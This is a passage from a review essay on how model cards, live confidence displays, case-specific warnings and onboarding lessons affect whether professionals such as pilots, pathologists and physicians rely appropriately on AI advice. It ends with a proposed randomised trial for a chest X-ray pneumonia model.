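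The descriptions also seem to have made people follow the AI more on ordinary reviews, perhaps because its failures seemed limited to the types described. This is useful if the list of failures is complete, but otherwise people may be less alert to unlisted ones. As in several earlier experiments, trust ratings did not change significantly.

### Live warnings

Developers can describe only the failures they have found, but a live display can show how confident a system is as conditions change. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots and a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence updated continuously. The display showed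 both the current confidence level and its recent trend, according to a presentation hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association.

Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working. This suggests the display helped them recover from wrong advice, though not necessarily reject it at the outset.

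An inaccurate decision aid can be worse than none. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. When the aid was inaccurate, pilots who had it performed worse than pilots without one. The harm was greatest with displays that gave commands instead of reporting the aircraft's status, probably because a command leaves a pilot less to check.

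A live display helps only if the confidence score falls when the system is likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used ratings from three other language models instead of the system's own score. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, the average rating with a red, amber or green traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

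This is the best recent evidence from professionals, but the trial tested the two cues together. The benchmark figure was the same for all six cases and could not have shown which three contained errors, so the traffic light probably accounted for more of the effect. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more bad advice or accepted more good advice. All of them had already trained in AI, but such training did not fully protect physicians in the similar trial that NEJM Clinician described, so the cues seem to have added something beyond general training.

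The traffic light is a second opinion, not a record of the model. It could turn green for a wrong answer if all the models made the same mistake.

### Teaching people when to rely

In *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's known strengths and limits, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to grade cancers severely. They compared this to what they learn about colleagues they ask for second opinions.

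*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard performance measures did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the AI, partly because the pathologists did not know their own error rates for each type of case. The team therefore wrote a rule that started from the pathologist's first impression. If pathologists were unsure whether a cancer belonged in grade group 1 or 2, and the AI chose 1, they should consider its answer carefully, because it could help them avoid grading the cancer too high.

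Twenty pathologists read the materials before an eight-week study of the AI and received a short summary each week. Of the 17 who completed a survey afterwards, nine mentioned the rule. These nine graded 78% of cases correctly with the AI's help, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without the AI, the figures were 71% and 69%.

The rule may have caused the difference, but the pathologists who remembered it may also have been the ones who paid most attention to the AI. The study had no comparison group without the materials. Nearly half of the pathologists did not mention the most useful sentence even after weekly reminders, which is discouraging because a clinician who reads a model card once is likely to retain less.

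Writing materials for users can expose gaps in a product while there is still time to fix them, and this benefit does not depend on anyone remembering the materials. In this case, pathologists worried more about missed tumours than false alarms, because they could catch a false alarm themselves, so the developers adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours. The developers also could not say at first how well the model handled difficult specimens, such as crushed tissue, because nobody had labelled them. They later added these labels, mainly to improve the model.

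Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested rules of this kind more directly in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Online participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an AI. Everyone first read a card, very similar to a model card, that described the AI's inputs and training data. It also gave the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on six types of image.

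Participants could not use some of the card's most striking figures. The AI was right on 86% of images with no traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. To know which figure applied, participants had to know whether the image contained a traffic light, which was the question they were trying to answer. They could more easily recognise daytime images, but the AI's accuracy on those (75%) was close to its average of 78%.

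The researchers then taught some participants when to rely on the AI. Software searched for groups of images where earlier participants had relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In each lesson, participants judged an example image and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the group's description and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on such images. After the last lesson, they repeated the ones they had got wrong.

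A second experiment used multiple-choice questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an older language model.

| Condition | Traffic lights, accuracy | Multiple choice, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI and card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Same, plus lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Same, plus on-screen recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Same, plus lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

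Only the lessons about traffic lights improved significantly on the AI and card. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since lessons using image groups from a different method led to 80.4% accuracy, and the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance. The lessons did not help with multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations already helped, because they often expressed uncertainty when the model could not answer.

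People seem to need help finding such rules. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants worked through nine examples and wrote their own lesson after each. Mozannar and colleagues report that only half accurately described the AI's strong and weak areas, and that this half performed significantly better than the rest.

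### Interactive cards

An interactive card lets readers try a model on their own examples. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) designed one after interviewing 10 experts. They then showed it to 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The analysts first read a standard card for a model that labels text as positive or negative, and almost half could not correctly explain what the model did.

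The interactive version opened with a plain summary. Analysts could enter their own sentences, compare the model's performance across groups and see a warning if a group contained few examples. Eighteen analysts found it easier to understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Several of the improvements, such as plainer language and a better layout, would work just as well on an ordinary card.

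The interviews did not test whether the card changed anyone's decisions. The analysts also resembled assessors more than operators, and one imagined opening six or seven cards to rule out unsuitable models. An interactive card could similarly help a hospital committee by letting it try difficult local cases before buying a tool. It looks less suitable for a clinician mid-shift, because one analyst expected to lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds.

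### Deciding before seeing the advice

Changing the order of work requires no document. Spillner and colleagues' experiment on university dropouts tested whether people are less likely to accept an AI's wrong advice if they commit to their own answer first. About half the participants did so, and their odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high as those of participants who saw the advice immediately.

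Earlier studies suggested the opposite. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less, and another in which answering first reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did. The new result may not apply to professionals, because the participants faced no consequences for mistakes. But hospitals should not assume that having staff answer first is a safe substitute for information about a tool's limits.

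The result also raises a problem for studies that measure reliance by asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice, such as Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists. If answering first changes how people treat the advice, the findings may not apply to a clinic where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

### What the successful designs share

| Method | Does it separate reliable from unreliable cases? | Effect on decisions |
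|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of weak areas (Cabrera and colleagues) | Yes, beside each affected case | Better than no AI in two of three tasks |
| Live confidence (McGuirl and Sarter) | Yes, continuously | Fewer stalls and more corrected responses |
| Traffic light and benchmark figure (Qazi and colleagues) | Yes, for each case | Higher diagnostic scores |
| Pathologists' rule (Cai and colleagues) | Yes, before use | Higher accuracy among those who recalled it, cause uncertain |
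| Lessons (Mozannar and colleagues) | Yes, before use | Better in one of two tasks |
| On-screen recommendations (Mozannar and colleagues) | Yes, for some cases | No significant gain |
| Interactive card (Crisan and colleagues) | Only if the reader explores it | Not measured |
| Deciding first (Spillner and colleagues) | No | More over-reliance here, less in some earlier work |

Results conflict on whether deciding first helps. Among the other methods, every one that improved decisions helped people tell reliable cases from unreliable ones. This supports the idea that such information is what matters, but the failures show that it is not enough. Participants could not use the traffic-light card's best figures because they could not tell which images the figures applied to. With the hotel reviews, participants could recognise the weak cases but apparently did not know what to do about them.

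Even information specific to each case doesn't help people tell good advice from bad if it looks equally convincing for both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) gave 274 people different kinds of explanation for an AI's answers, and none improved reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included similar examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

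### A trial that would test a model card

The missing trial would give professionals the same model and the same cases but different records. Suppose it used an AI that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays and does badly on images from portable machines. Hospital doctors would be assigned at random to one of three groups:

- **No record:** doctors see the X-ray and the AI's answer.
- **Standard card:** doctors also read a model card before starting and can reopen it at any time. It gives the AI's overall accuracy, its lower accuracy on portable images, and advice to rely on their own reading of those images.
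- **Case-specific limits:** doctors see the same limit and advice in one line beside each portable image, and nothing beside the others.

The card and the warning would contain the same limit and advice, so the trial could show whether the timing of that information affects doctors' decisions. Each doctor would read 60 X-rays, chosen to include some where the warning applied but the AI was right and some where the warning did not apply but the AI was wrong.

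| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Portable machine | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed machine | 32 | 8 |

The main results would be how often doctors agreed with the AI in each of the four cells. If the warning worked, doctors would fall back on their own judgement for portable images. A doctor who is right 80% of the time without the AI would then agree with about 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If agreement with right and wrong answers fell by the same amount, the warning would have made doctors more suspicious but no better at catching errors. Lower agreement on fixed-machine images would mean the caution had spread too far, as it seems to have done with antidepressants. Higher agreement with wrong answers on those images would suggest that the absence of a warning had reassured doctors.

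Doctors would see the AI's answer immediately, as they would at work. Some would agree with it by coincidence, but random assignment should make this about equally common in every group. To also count how often doctors switch answers after seeing the AI's, as Küper and colleagues did, the researchers could ask a random minority in each group to answer before seeing it. They would ask only a minority because asking everyone might alter reliance.

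The trial would need about 225 doctors, roughly half as many clinicians as Jabbour and colleagues recruited for their study of biased AI. This estimate assumes that doctors shown no record accept half of the wrong answers on portable images, and that individual doctors' rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About 75 doctors in each of the three groups would then give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance rate to 40%.

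The groups should contain similar mixes of junior and senior doctors, because the evidence is mixed on who resists bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which wrong advice with a convincing rationale did not reduce physicians' accuracy, while medical students deferred to it more. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, however, both radiologists and other physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice when reading chest X-rays.

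Three months later, the doctors would read a new set of X-rays. They could still open the card, but nobody would remind them to, and the software would record whether they did. By then many might have forgotten about portable machines, but the on-screen warning would still appear whenever it applied.
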